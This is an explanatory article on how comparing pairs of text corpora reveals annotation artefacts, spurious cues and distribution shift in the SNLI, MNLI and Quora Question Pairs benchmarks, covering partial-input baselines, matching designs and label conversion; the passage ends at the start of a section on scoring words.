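# Using pairs of text corpora to find shortcuts and distribution shift in language models

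## The tasks, the datasets and the problem of shortcuts

A corpus pair is two sets of texts chosen so that comparing them answers a question about data or about a model. Researchers build such pairs from benchmarks, which are labelled collections used to train and score language models. They may compare two collections for the same task, or split one collection by its labels. The comparison can reveal a word or pattern that lets a model predict the right answer without understanding the text. It can also show what changes when a model trained on one collection is applied to another.

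The examples here come from two tasks, natural language inference and paraphrase identification, and from three datasets that appeared between 2015 and 2017.

### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these examples in their instructions to the people who wrote the dataset presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

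In paraphrase identification, a model decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The question-and-answer website Quora gave an example of a duplicate in an announcement preserved in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*. It paired "What is the most populous state in the USA?" with a second question that asks the same thing in different words. An invented example of a non-duplicate is the first question paired with "Which state in the USA has the largest area?", which shares most of its words but has a different answer.

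The tasks are closely related. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Extracting and Filtering Paraphrases by Bridging Natural Language Inference and Paraphrasing*, treat two sentences as paraphrases when each entails the other. They also point out that Quora's definition of a duplicate is looser because it depends on intent. For example, people who ask "How do I learn SQL?" and "Which is the best book for SQL?" want the same thing, but the questions differ in meaning.

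### Three datasets and how people made them

For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues took their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw captions without the photographs. For each one, they wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each chose a label. Counting the caption writer's label, each of these pairs had five votes, and a label with at least three became the gold label. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority.

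Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept this method but replaced the captions with more varied text. Captions describe concrete scenes, so SNLI rarely mentions time, belief or possibility. The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) takes its premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, but all ten appear in the development and test data, so researchers can score a model both on genres it was trained on ("matched") and on genres it wasn't ("mismatched"). The 387 workers answered prompts much like SNLI's, adapted slightly to each genre.

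Quora built Quora Question Pairs (QQP) from questions already on its site and released each pair with a label marking it as duplicate or not. Its first sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. The company warned that the dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site. Kaggle, which ran a competition on the data, said the labels came from human experts and called the labels "inherently subjective", in a text reproduced in NodePit's *JKISeason3-30*.

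| | SNLI | MNLI | QQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First text | photo caption | sentence from one of ten genres | question from Quora |
| Second text | a worker writes it to fit a label | a worker writes it to fit a label | another question from Quora |
| Pairs | 550,152 training, 10,000 development, 10,000 test | 392,702 training, 20,000 development, 20,000 test | 404,290 with public labels |
| Most common label | 34.3% of test pairs | 35.6% and 36.5% in the two halves of the test set | 63.08% non-duplicate |

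The QQP figures are those of Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, and they need some care. Lan and Xu (2018), in *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference, and Question Answering*, call the same dataset balanced, which the full release is not. Some researchers do use a balanced test set, on which guessing one label scores 50%, so anyone who quotes an accuracy on QQP has to check which split it belongs to. (Sharma and colleagues also write that 79.22% of the questions appear more than once. By their own counts, 111,780 of 537,933 do, about 21%; the 79% are the questions that appear only once.)

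These benchmarks are old, and Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that developers of large language models had almost stopped reporting NLI scores, although the tests still separated larger models from smaller ones. They also read 40 MNLI errors by the strongest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, and found some ambiguity in every one. When a model that good gets an MNLI example wrong, the label may be debatable, and researchers have to rule that out before attributing the error to something in the model.

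### How a cue gets into the data

A worker who has to write a false caption for "A woman is playing a guitar on stage" can quickly write "A woman is not playing a guitar." Adding "not" works for nearly any premise, so the worker keeps doing it. Suppose the worker writes 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and "not" appears in 60 of the contradictions, 5 of the entailments and 5 of the neutral sentences. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not" will be right 60 times out of 70, without using the premises.

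The word "not" is a cue here, meaning a surface feature of the input that may predict the label. It is also an annotation artefact, which is a cue that entered a dataset through the way its examples were written, selected or labelled. The link between "not" and contradiction is a spurious correlation because it holds in this dataset but is not part of the task and need not hold elsewhere. These terms describe the dataset, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. If a model trained on it learns to answer "contradiction" when the input contains "not", the model has a shortcut, which is a learned decision rule that rests on a spurious correlation.

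*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a stronger definition, in which a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. When testing a model, it is better to leave failure to transfer out of the definition, because it needs separate evidence.

Real workers behave like the invented one. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Gururangan and colleagues argued in 2018 that workers adopt habits to save effort when they write hypotheses. In SNLI and MNLI, workers receive the label before they write the sentence, so any habit they follow for one label and not the others becomes a cue. Bowman and colleagues caught a few workers reusing one sentence for many prompts and warned against it, but reuse continued. *WikiCheck* (Trokhymovych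 and Saez-Trumper, 2021) found that the fifteen most frequent SNLI hypotheses fall mostly under entailment or contradiction. Hypothesis length also varies with the label in both SNLI and MNLI.

In QQP, the cue comes from how the question pairs were selected. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) ignored the wording of the questions and counted how often each one occurs in the dataset. Pairs of two frequent questions tend to be duplicates, while pairs of one frequent and one rare question tend not to be. They guessed that this happens because the "related questions" added later appear only a few times each, but they could not check this without the details of Quora's procedure.

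They also give a small model of how selection can do this. Let $Y=1$ mean that a pair is a duplicate, and let $l$ be a feature, such as a count, that has nothing to do with meaning. Before selection $l$ carries no information about $Y$. The collector goes looking for a duplicate with probability $P(S=1 \mid l)$ and for a non-duplicate otherwise, and keeps a pair only if it turns out to be what he was looking for. Among the pairs he keeps,

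$$\hat P(Y=1 \mid l) = \frac{P(Y=1)\,P(S=1 \mid l)}{P(Y=1)\,P(S=1 \mid l) + P(Y=0)\,P(S=0 \mid l)}.$$

If duplicates and non-duplicates were initially equally common, and the collector wanted duplicates 80% of the time when both questions were frequent, then 80% of the frequent pairs he kept would be duplicates, and the feature would predict the label only because of his choices.

Other choices in building a dataset would create other cues. If most of the non-duplicates were questions on unrelated topics, a model could identify the duplicates from shared words alone. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish counterpart to QQP whose makers guarded against such easy cases by picking similar-looking questions as non-duplicates.

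### Three kinds of distribution shift

A spurious correlation matters when the data changes, and data can change in more than one way. Write $x$ for an input, say a premise with its hypothesis, and $y$ for the label. The probability of drawing the two together factors as

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The training data has a distribution $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes which inputs occur and $P(y \mid x)$ is the rule that links an input to its label. Distribution shift is any difference between $P(x,y)$ and the distribution of the test data, $Q(x,y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

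In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes but the rule for labeling them stays the same. The difference between SNLI and MNLI comes close to this. Williams and colleagues found negation in 5% of SNLI's development examples and 31% of MNLI's, and modal verbs such as "might" in under 1% of SNLI's and 28% of MNLI's. We can reasonably assume that the labeling rule stayed the same, because the instructions were nearly identical and all five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the validated pairs in SNLI and 58.2% in MNLI.

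**Label shift** is a change in the label proportions. If the joint distribution is factored the other way, as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, then $P(y)$ changes while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. SNLI has a third of each label only because every worker had to write one sentence for each of the three labels. Zhang and colleagues note that most pairs would be neutral if sentences were paired at random. An NLI model that checks claims against search results could meet a similarly high share of neutral pairs. QQP contains a real case, since *GLUE* (2018), a suite of language-understanding tests that includes QQP, reports different label proportions in the training and test sets.

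Label shift can alter $P(y \mid x)$ even though nobody has redefined a label. By Bayes' rule,

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\,w(y')}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Here $x$ is only the presence of "not", which meant contradiction 86% of the time in the earlier example of the invented worker. If the worker's writing habits stay the same but 90% of the pairs are neutral and 5% carry each of the other labels, "not" goes with contradiction only 39% of the time and with neutral 58%.

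In **concept shift**, $P(y \mid x)$ changes because people label the same input differently. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences in which one reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same event, but neutral if they may be about different boats. Two teams with different conventions would give identical text different labels, and no model could match both sets of labels from the text alone.

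It is easy to mistake a change in the inputs for a change in the rule, because a cue is only a part of the input. Write $c$ for the presence of the cue. Then

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_{x \text{ with } c} P(x \mid c)\,P(y \mid x),$$

an average of the rule over all the inputs that contain the cue. A different mix of inputs moves that average even if every single input keeps its label. So when "not" goes with contradiction in one corpus and with nothing in particular in another, the two sets of annotators may still agree perfectly on what a contradiction is.

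Real pairs of datasets often mix these kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions in the field, partly because they simplify computation, and that critics have objected that neither alone is enough for common problems.

### Why held-out data hides a shortcut

Models are usually tested by their accuracy on examples held back from training. If those examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, this accuracy estimates how often the model is right under $P(x,y)$, the distribution that contains the spurious correlation. Bhullar (2023) observes in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* that the training, validation and test sets contain the same artefacts. Annotators who habitually put "not" in contradictions did so in both the training and test sets, so a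 model that exploits the word gains accuracy on both. A larger test set only makes the estimate of accuracy under $P(x,y)$ more precise.

The usual precautions do not help much. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no caption appears in more than one part of SNLI, but the same writing habits can appear in the hypotheses of every part. Relabelling does not catch these habits either, because the extra annotators check whether the label is correct, and "A woman is not playing a guitar" really is a contradiction. The mismatched half of MNLI changes the genre of the premise, but people still write the hypotheses on request, one per label.

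Sharma and colleagues showed on QQP that the way the data is split can greatly affect a classifier's score. They trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, on sequences of up to three words. With a random split, it scored 78.8% on the validation data. When no question appeared in both the training and validation data, it scored 65.9%, barely above the 63.1% from always answering "non-duplicate". Much of the first score seems to have depended on questions the classifier had already seen. The stricter split removes this advantage, but a classifier could still rely on a cue like "not".

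*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes that researchers have often found scores on data from the training distribution to be a poor predictor of wider generalisation. Exposing a shortcut requires examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. HANS (for NLI) and PAWS (for paraphrases) are test sets built to provide such examples.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

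Finding that a word predicts the label is not enough to show that a model is broken. That inference involves three different claims, and QQP shows how much they differ.

Zhang and colleagues predicted QQP labels from counts alone, with 79.63% accuracy on a balanced test set. The corpora of duplicate and non-duplicate pairs therefore differ in a way that has nothing to do with meaning. The test didn't involve a language model, so we can't infer from it what any model does.

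To test whether a model relies on the difference, they trained a neural network on the text of the QQP questions and then gave it 517,970 pairs in which each question was matched with itself. All of these pairs are duplicates, so a model that judged only meaning should give them about the same score. The network tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once in the data. This is fairly direct evidence that it had learned the pattern, but it does not show how much of the network's ordinary accuracy came from it.

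Whether a model will fail elsewhere depends on the new data as much as on the model. Testing this for QQP requires labelled pairs from another source, in which a question's frequency is unrelated to its label. A model can rely on a cue without losing accuracy if the cue also holds in the new data. Sentences with negation lean towards contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, so a model that uses "not" as a shortcut could carry it from one dataset to the other and even score higher because of it. A model with no shortcut could still do worse on MNLI because MNLI's sentences are longer and harder.

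## Choosing and building the pair

Any two collections of text differ in many ways. A difference is informative only if the researcher knows what else changed with it, and that depends on how the pair was built. There are four common designs.

- A **two-corpus pair** takes its texts from two datasets for the same task, such as SNLI and MNLI.
- A **two-label pair** splits one dataset by its labels, for example into the hypotheses of entailments and those of contradictions.
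- A **right/wrong pair** splits inputs by whether a model, or one of two models, answers them correctly.
- A **challenge set** is a test set in which a known cue no longer predicts the label, or predicts the wrong one. Researchers can compare it with its parent, the dataset whose cue it is meant to break.

| Design | What stays the same | What differs | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
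| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-corpus pair | task and, ideally, label scheme | source, writers, instructions | What new kinds of text will a model meet? | Which of them will cause errors? |
| Two-label pair | dataset | label, and whatever came in with it | Which surface features go with a label? | Does any model use them? |
| Right/wrong pair | dataset and model | whether the answer is correct | What do the errors have in common? | Did that feature cause them? |
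| Challenge set and parent | task and label scheme | link between cue and label, plus side effects | Did the makers change only what they meant to? | How common are such inputs in real use? |

The second column lists conditions that the researcher has to ensure, and they don't always hold. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) discusses SUBJ, a dataset that several groups have used to test whether models recognise subjective sentences. Its subjective sentences are 5,000 snippets of film reviews, and its mostly objective ones are 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. Label and source change together, so nobody can tell from the two halves whether the label or the source produced a given difference.

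In a right/wrong pair, the two corpora can differ in their mix of labels as well as in correctness. If a model answers "contradiction" too often, its errors will mostly be on entailment and neutral examples, and a comparison will mostly find the vocabulary of those labels. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose OpenD5 collection contains such pairs, avoids this problem in one comparison by using only inputs with the same correct label. It also uses two models, and compares the inputs that only one model got right with the inputs that only the other got right. This leaves out the inputs that both models get wrong, which probably include many of the mislabelled examples.

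A challenge set should differ from ordinary data in the way its makers intended. The 2022 paper by Zhong and colleagues describes a test of numerical reasoning as containing more number words, as one would hope. If its sentences were also much longer, their length might explain a model's lower score.

### What counts as one text

A pair of NLI corpora can be built from premises, hypotheses or whole examples, and the choice affects what a count means. Williams and colleagues counted negation across whole examples when they found more of it in MNLI than in SNLI. They counted a "not" in the premise the same as one in the hypothesis, so the result doesn't show whether MNLI's workers wrote more negations or its source texts already contained them.

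Measuring a feature that relates two texts requires keeping the texts of each example together. Williams and colleagues found that the premise and hypothesis share more than 37% of their words in 30% of MNLI examples and 29% of SNLI examples, so the corpora are similar on this measure even though their premises differ greatly. In 2.5% of SNLI examples and 0.9% of MNLI examples, the worker made the hypothesis just by deleting words from the premise. Neither comparison is possible if premises and hypotheses are pooled separately, because the pairing is lost.

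A reasonable rule is to use the smallest unit of text that can contain the suspected cue. If the cue is the word "not" in a hypothesis, that unit is the hypothesis alone. For word overlap, it is the whole example, premise and hypothesis together, with the overlap computed as a number.

### Making the labels comparable

SNLI and MNLI use the same three labels, but many datasets have only two. Bowman and colleagues needed two labels to run some older systems, so they merged contradiction and neutral into "nonentailment". With two labels, always answering "nonentailment" scores 66% on SNLI, about twice the score of the best single answer with three labels.

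Merging labels can also weaken a cue. The hypothetical worker in the previous section put "not" in 60 of 100 contradictions and in 5 of 100 hypotheses for each of the other labels. After the merger, the word appears in 32.5% of nonentailments (65 of 200), compared with 5% of entailments. It's better to look for cues with the original labels and merge only for a comparison that needs it.

Scores are harder to convert than labels. SICK, a set of sentence pairs, has a relatedness score for each pair. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into duplicates and non-duplicates with a cut-off of 3.6, chosen because it put about half of the pairs on each side. A pair scoring 3.7 might not be a duplicate by Quora's standard, so some of the difference between SICK and QQP may come from the cut-off. Trying a few other cut-offs would show how much of the difference depends on that choice.

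Even within SNLI, a validated pair can have two labels, the one the hypothesis was written for and the majority label, and they differ in 6.8% of cases. The first is the right one for studying writing habits because the writer had it in mind, while the majority label is better for scoring a model. Researchers normally leave out pairs that have no majority label.

### Matching length and topic

A longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Suppose each word in two corpora has a 1% chance of being "not", independently of the others. A 14-word text then contains at least one "not" with probability $1 - 0.99^{14} \approx 13\%$, and a 22-word text with probability $1 - 0.99^{22} \approx 20\%$. Premises average 14.1 words in SNLI and 22.3 in MNLI, so length alone could produce a gap of about seven percentage points between them, even if their writers used "not" equally often.

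The usual remedy is to compare texts of equal length. For each SNLI premise of $l$ words, the researcher draws an MNLI premise of $l$ words and discards what is left over. If $h$ is the feature and $m(l)$ is the share of texts of length $l$ in the matched sample, the remaining difference is

$$\Delta = \sum_l m(l)\,\bigl[P_A(h \mid l) - P_B(h \mid l)\bigr].$$

An easier version uses only MNLI's fiction genre, which has 77,348 training examples. Its premises average 14.4 words, almost the same as SNLI's. The lengths can still be distributed differently, so the distributions need to be compared too.

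Corpora matched on one property can still differ on others, and no genre matches SNLI on both premise length and the share of premises that are complete sentences. An automatic parser found a complete sentence in 94% of the fiction premises but in only 74% of SNLI's, because many captions are fragments such as "a soccer game with multiple males playing". Telephone conversations come closest to SNLI's share, at 71%, but their premises are longer, averaging 25.9 words.

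Differences in topic need the same care, because a large irrelevant difference can hide a small one that matters. Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example, in which the goal is to find differences in topic between an English and a German corpus. A simple word-based classifier picks out "the" and "die", which separate the corpora well but have nothing to do with topic. MNLI's genre labels allow rough matching by topic. QQP has no such labels, but a researcher could group its questions by similarity, without looking at whether they are duplicates, and then compare within groups.

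Matching can also remove the difference one wants to find. Hypothesis length varies with the label in SNLI, so pools of entailments and contradictions matched for length will show no length cue. Likewise, someone studying how MNLI differs from an SNLI model's training data should keep MNLI's longer premises, because they are part of that difference. Reporting the difference before and after matching shows how much of it the matched property accounts for.

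### Duplicates and the half set aside

A sentence that occurs 200 times in a corpus can make all its words look like cues. Removing repeats fixes this, but in these datasets repetition may itself be an artefact. Zhang and colleagues found that the more often a hypothesis recurs in SNLI, the more likely its label is entailment. It helps to count both every occurrence, which reflects what a model sees in training, and every distinct text, which shows whether a cue appears beyond a few frequently repeated sentences.

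Before reading any of the texts, the researcher should set half of them aside for checking whatever differences turn up in the rest. If there are no real cues, testing 1,000 words at the usual 5% significance level will still produce about 50 false ones. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues searched only half of each corpus for differences, and human raters then checked some of them on samples from the other half. Of the 3,296 differences the system produced, the researchers picked 21 that seemed relevant and likely to hold up, and kept 13 after the check.

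To choose the 13, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those kept, here to 10%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.10 \times k/m$, and keeps the first $k$. (With 21 tests, the limit for the thirteenth is $0.10 \times 13/21 \approx 0.062$. The largest p-value they kept is 0.070, so it looks as if only twelve should have passed.)

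Related texts have to go into the same half, or the check will partly repeat the search. In SNLI, that means keeping all the hypotheses for one premise together. Bowman and colleagues split SNLI by caption, but each photograph has about five captions, so a stricter split would also keep all the captions for a photograph together. Whoever runs the comparison should write down each suspected difference and its direction before opening the second half, and then test it there once.

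### Single questions from QQP

To look for cues in QQP, one can split up the pairs and put the questions from duplicate pairs in one pool and those from non-duplicate pairs in another. According to O'Reilly's *Presenting the dataset*, QQP has 149,306 duplicate pairs and 255,045 non-duplicate pairs, so the pools hold 298,612 and 510,090 questions, counting repeats.

"How do I cook rice?" may come from either kind of pair, depending on the question beside it. In a blog post about the dataset, the software company Explosion remarked that no single word reveals whether two questions are duplicates. If that held exactly, the two pools would be alike. For a question $q$ and a label $Y$, with $Y=1$ for duplicates, Bayes' rule gives

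$$\frac{P(q \mid Y=1)}{P(q \mid Y=0)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid q)}{P(Y=0 \mid q)} \cdot \frac{P(Y=0)}{P(Y=1)}.$$

If every question has the same 37% chance of coming from a duplicate pair, the right-hand side of the formula is 1, and each question is equally common in both pools. The formula also works for single words. If half of the questions containing "best" came from duplicate pairs, "best" would be 1.7 times as frequent in the paraphrase pool as in the other pool. The word would then help predict the label without any comparison of the questions' meanings.

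The most likely explanation is selection, since the "related questions" that Quora added may differ in style or subject from the rest. People also ask some questions more often than others, so a question about losing weight may really have more duplicates on the site than one about a particular tax form. Annotators may also be stricter on some subjects than on others. QQP alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in each case a model could learn to guess the label from only one of the two questions.

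The design cannot detect word overlap, because overlap exists only between the two questions of a pair. Take four questions:

- A: How do I cook rice?
- B: What is the best way to cook rice?
- C: How do I fix a bike?
- D: What is the best way to fix a bike?

Suppose the duplicate pairs are A–B and C–D, and the non-duplicate pairs are A–C and B–D. Both pools then contain the same four questions, so comparing them will show no difference. But a program could still be right every time by answering "duplicate" whenever two questions share their main verb and noun. Finding no difference between the pools is therefore weak evidence that QQP is free of cues.

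All four questions also occur under both labels, which is not an error, because the label describes a pair rather than a single question. Dropping such questions to get cleaner pools would exaggerate the difference between the pools, since these questions make them more alike. It would also remove mainly the questions that recur, and in QQP the number of times a question occurs is itself related to the label. Sharma and colleagues found that the 21% of questions that occur more than once make up about 47% of all the questions in the pairs, counting repeats.

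A better way is to split each question between the pools. If $q$ occurs in $d_q$ duplicate pairs and $n_q$ non-duplicate pairs, it gets a weight of $d_q/(d_q+n_q)$ in the paraphrase pool and $n_q/(d_q+n_q)$ in the other. A question with three duplicate pairs and one non-duplicate pair gets a weight of 3/4 in the paraphrase pool and 1/4 in the other.

Recurring questions also connect the pairs to one another. *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (2020) treats QQP as a network in which questions are points and labelled pairs are links. If A and B are paraphrases, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. Inferring labels this way enlarged the training set by 60.7%. These extra pairs would distort a comparison of pools, because the pools would no longer reflect how Quora selected its data. For example, ten questions joined in a chain by nine duplicate pairs would yield 45 pairs, with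 every question appearing nine times. The network is still useful for setting half the data aside, because it shows which questions are rewordings of each other.

The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Group the questions that paraphrase links connect, directly or through other questions, and assign each group at random to the search half or the held-out half.
2. Put both questions of every pair into the pool for that pair's label, keeping each question in the half its group belongs to.
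3. Merge questions that are identical apart from capitals and spacing, and record $d_q$ and $n_q$ for each.
4. Search for differences twice, once counting every occurrence and once using the weights.
5. Test what turns up on the held-out half, and measure word overlap separately on the intact pairs.

### Premises and hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI

The premises of SNLI and MNLI existed before either project began, so differences between them come from the sources and from how the researchers selected sentences. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that SNLI's premises more often involve physical activity, such as walking or climbing, which fits a corpus of photo captions. A difference like this is evidence of distribution shift rather than an annotation artefact, since no annotator on either project wrote the premises.

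The hypotheses also reflect the premises, because a worker who sees a caption about climbing will write about climbing. They reflect the workers' habits and the instructions too, and these are hard to separate. The parser classified about 89% of SNLI's hypotheses and 98% of MNLI's as complete sentences. The instructions explain this difference better than the premises do. SNLI's workers were asked for an "alternate caption" and could write bare noun phrases, while MNLI's were asked for a "sentence". MNLI's telephone premises are as fragmentary as SNLI's captions, yet 97% of the hypotheses written for them are complete.

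Each corpus has a built-in control that QQP lacks. Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label for the same premise, so splitting the premises by the writer's label should give three nearly identical pools. If the pools differ noticeably, the researcher probably made a mistake when filtering or joining the data. If the premises match but the hypotheses differ, the difference must have arisen when the workers wrote hypotheses to fit the labels. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a false statement about a scene has to say something different from a true one.

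To compare writing habits across the two corpora, it is best to take the difference between labels inside each corpus first. Let $P_S(h \mid C)$ be the share of SNLI's contradictions whose hypothesis has feature $h$, and use $E$ for entailment and $M$ for MNLI. The quantity of interest is

$$\bigl[P_S(h \mid C) - P_S(h \mid E)\bigr] - \bigl[P_M(h \mid C) - P_M(h \mid E)\bigr].$$

If MNLI's sources make "not" more common by the same number of percentage points in every kind of hypothesis, the gap between contradictions and entailments stays the same. Suppose "not" appears in 20% of the contradictions and 2% of the entailments in one corpus, and in 30% and 12% in the other. Both rates are 10 points higher in the second corpus, but the gap is 18 points in each.

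## Measuring which surface cues predict the label

The quickest way to measure how well a corpus's surface features predict the label is to give a classifier only part of each input. For example, nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without knowing the premise, so a classifier given only hypotheses should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses probably contain cues to the label.

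### Hiding the premise

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that gets only part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps.

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

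The score means little until one compares it with the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label.

Removing the premises only when testing a model trained on full examples is not a substitute for the third step. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT, a widely used language model, scored 35.5% in such a test on the matched half of MNLI's development set, against a majority baseline of 35.4%. The paper treats this as an unbiased guess. But BERT had not been trained on examples without premises, and if it gave nearly all of them the same label, it would score about 35% whatever it had learned about hypotheses. Training from scratch avoids this problem, although the score then describes the dataset rather than BERT.

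Two groups ran the full procedure on SNLI and MNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a text. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018) used a neural network that processes the words in order. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (*Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, 2021) repeated the test with RoBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model.

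| Accuracy from hypotheses alone | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority baseline | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Neural network | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.6% | 59.8% | 60.9% |

(The neural network's MNLI scores are for the development sets, because the test labels aren't public. The fastText scores come with the same majority baselines, so they are probably for the development sets too. RoBERTa-large's scores have slightly different baselines: 33.8%, 35.6% and 36.5%.)

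FastText comes within five points of RoBERTa-large on SNLI, so most of the label information in the hypotheses is in single words and word pairs. Some of fastText's correct answers are lucky guesses, though. Suppose cues determine its answer on a share $s$ of the examples, all of which it gets right, and it guesses on the rest, getting a third of them right. Its SNLI accuracy is then $s + (1-s)/3 = 0.67$, so $s$ is roughly 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for MNLI.

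Interpreting a hypothesis-only score also requires the full-input score. ANLI is a dataset whose writers tried to produce hypotheses that a model would get wrong, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced it, reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on it. Given only the hypotheses, Saxon and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored 48.2% on ANLI and 71.6% on SNLI. With the premises as well, it scored 54.0% on ANLI and 90.6% on SNLI, so adding the premise raised accuracy by only 5.8 points on ANLI, compared with 19.0 on SNLI.

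Accuracy above the baseline doesn't always come from an artefact. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. In one of the six, SPR, the hypotheses are about whether something in the premise was sentient. Their classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which a person could do just by knowing what experts and campaigns are. In another dataset, FN+, the cue seems to have been bad grammar. In a sample of hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

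Some cues also remain after translation. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual model on MNLI's English hypotheses and tested it on the hypotheses in XNLI, which consists of human translations into 14 other languages. It scored 55.0%, against a baseline of 33.3%. They conclude that part of the leakage comes from what people chose to write, not just from their English wording. That seems right, although a multilingual model may also treat "not" and its translations alike, so this result doesn't rule out negation as a cue.

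*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how language models find the error in an AI agent's failed run, points out that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists but doesn't show that models use it. Testing whether a model ignores the premise requires changing the model's inputs, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) does.

### Negation and other writing habits

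A partial-input score doesn't identify the cues, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out. To find them, one has to look at the words. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. Poliak and colleagues divided each word's count under a label by its total count. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "no" occurs 31 times, 84% of them in contradictions.

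Negation is only one way to contradict a caption quickly. Three of the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps", since a sleeping person isn't doing whatever the caption describes. Another is "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so no single word can explain an accuracy of 67%, and workers evidently had many such habits.

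Workers often wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding adjectives or a purpose. These habits also affect length. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have at least nine words, while 60% of its entailments have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

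Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to SNLI's instructions. Their example of an entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most closely tied to entailment in the dataset. The neutral example ended in "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses predict the neutral label. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require giving other workers different examples.

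They also used their fastText classifier to make a right/wrong pair, calling the test examples it got right "Easy" and the rest "Hard". They then tested three models that see the premise. The best one scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy examples and 72.7% on its Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But the Easy examples may be easier for other reasons as well, and the Hard set has cues of its own. For example, if fastText correctly labels most contradictions that contain "no", those go into the Easy set, and most of the Hard examples that contain "no" have one of the other two labels.

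### Three ways to score a word

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

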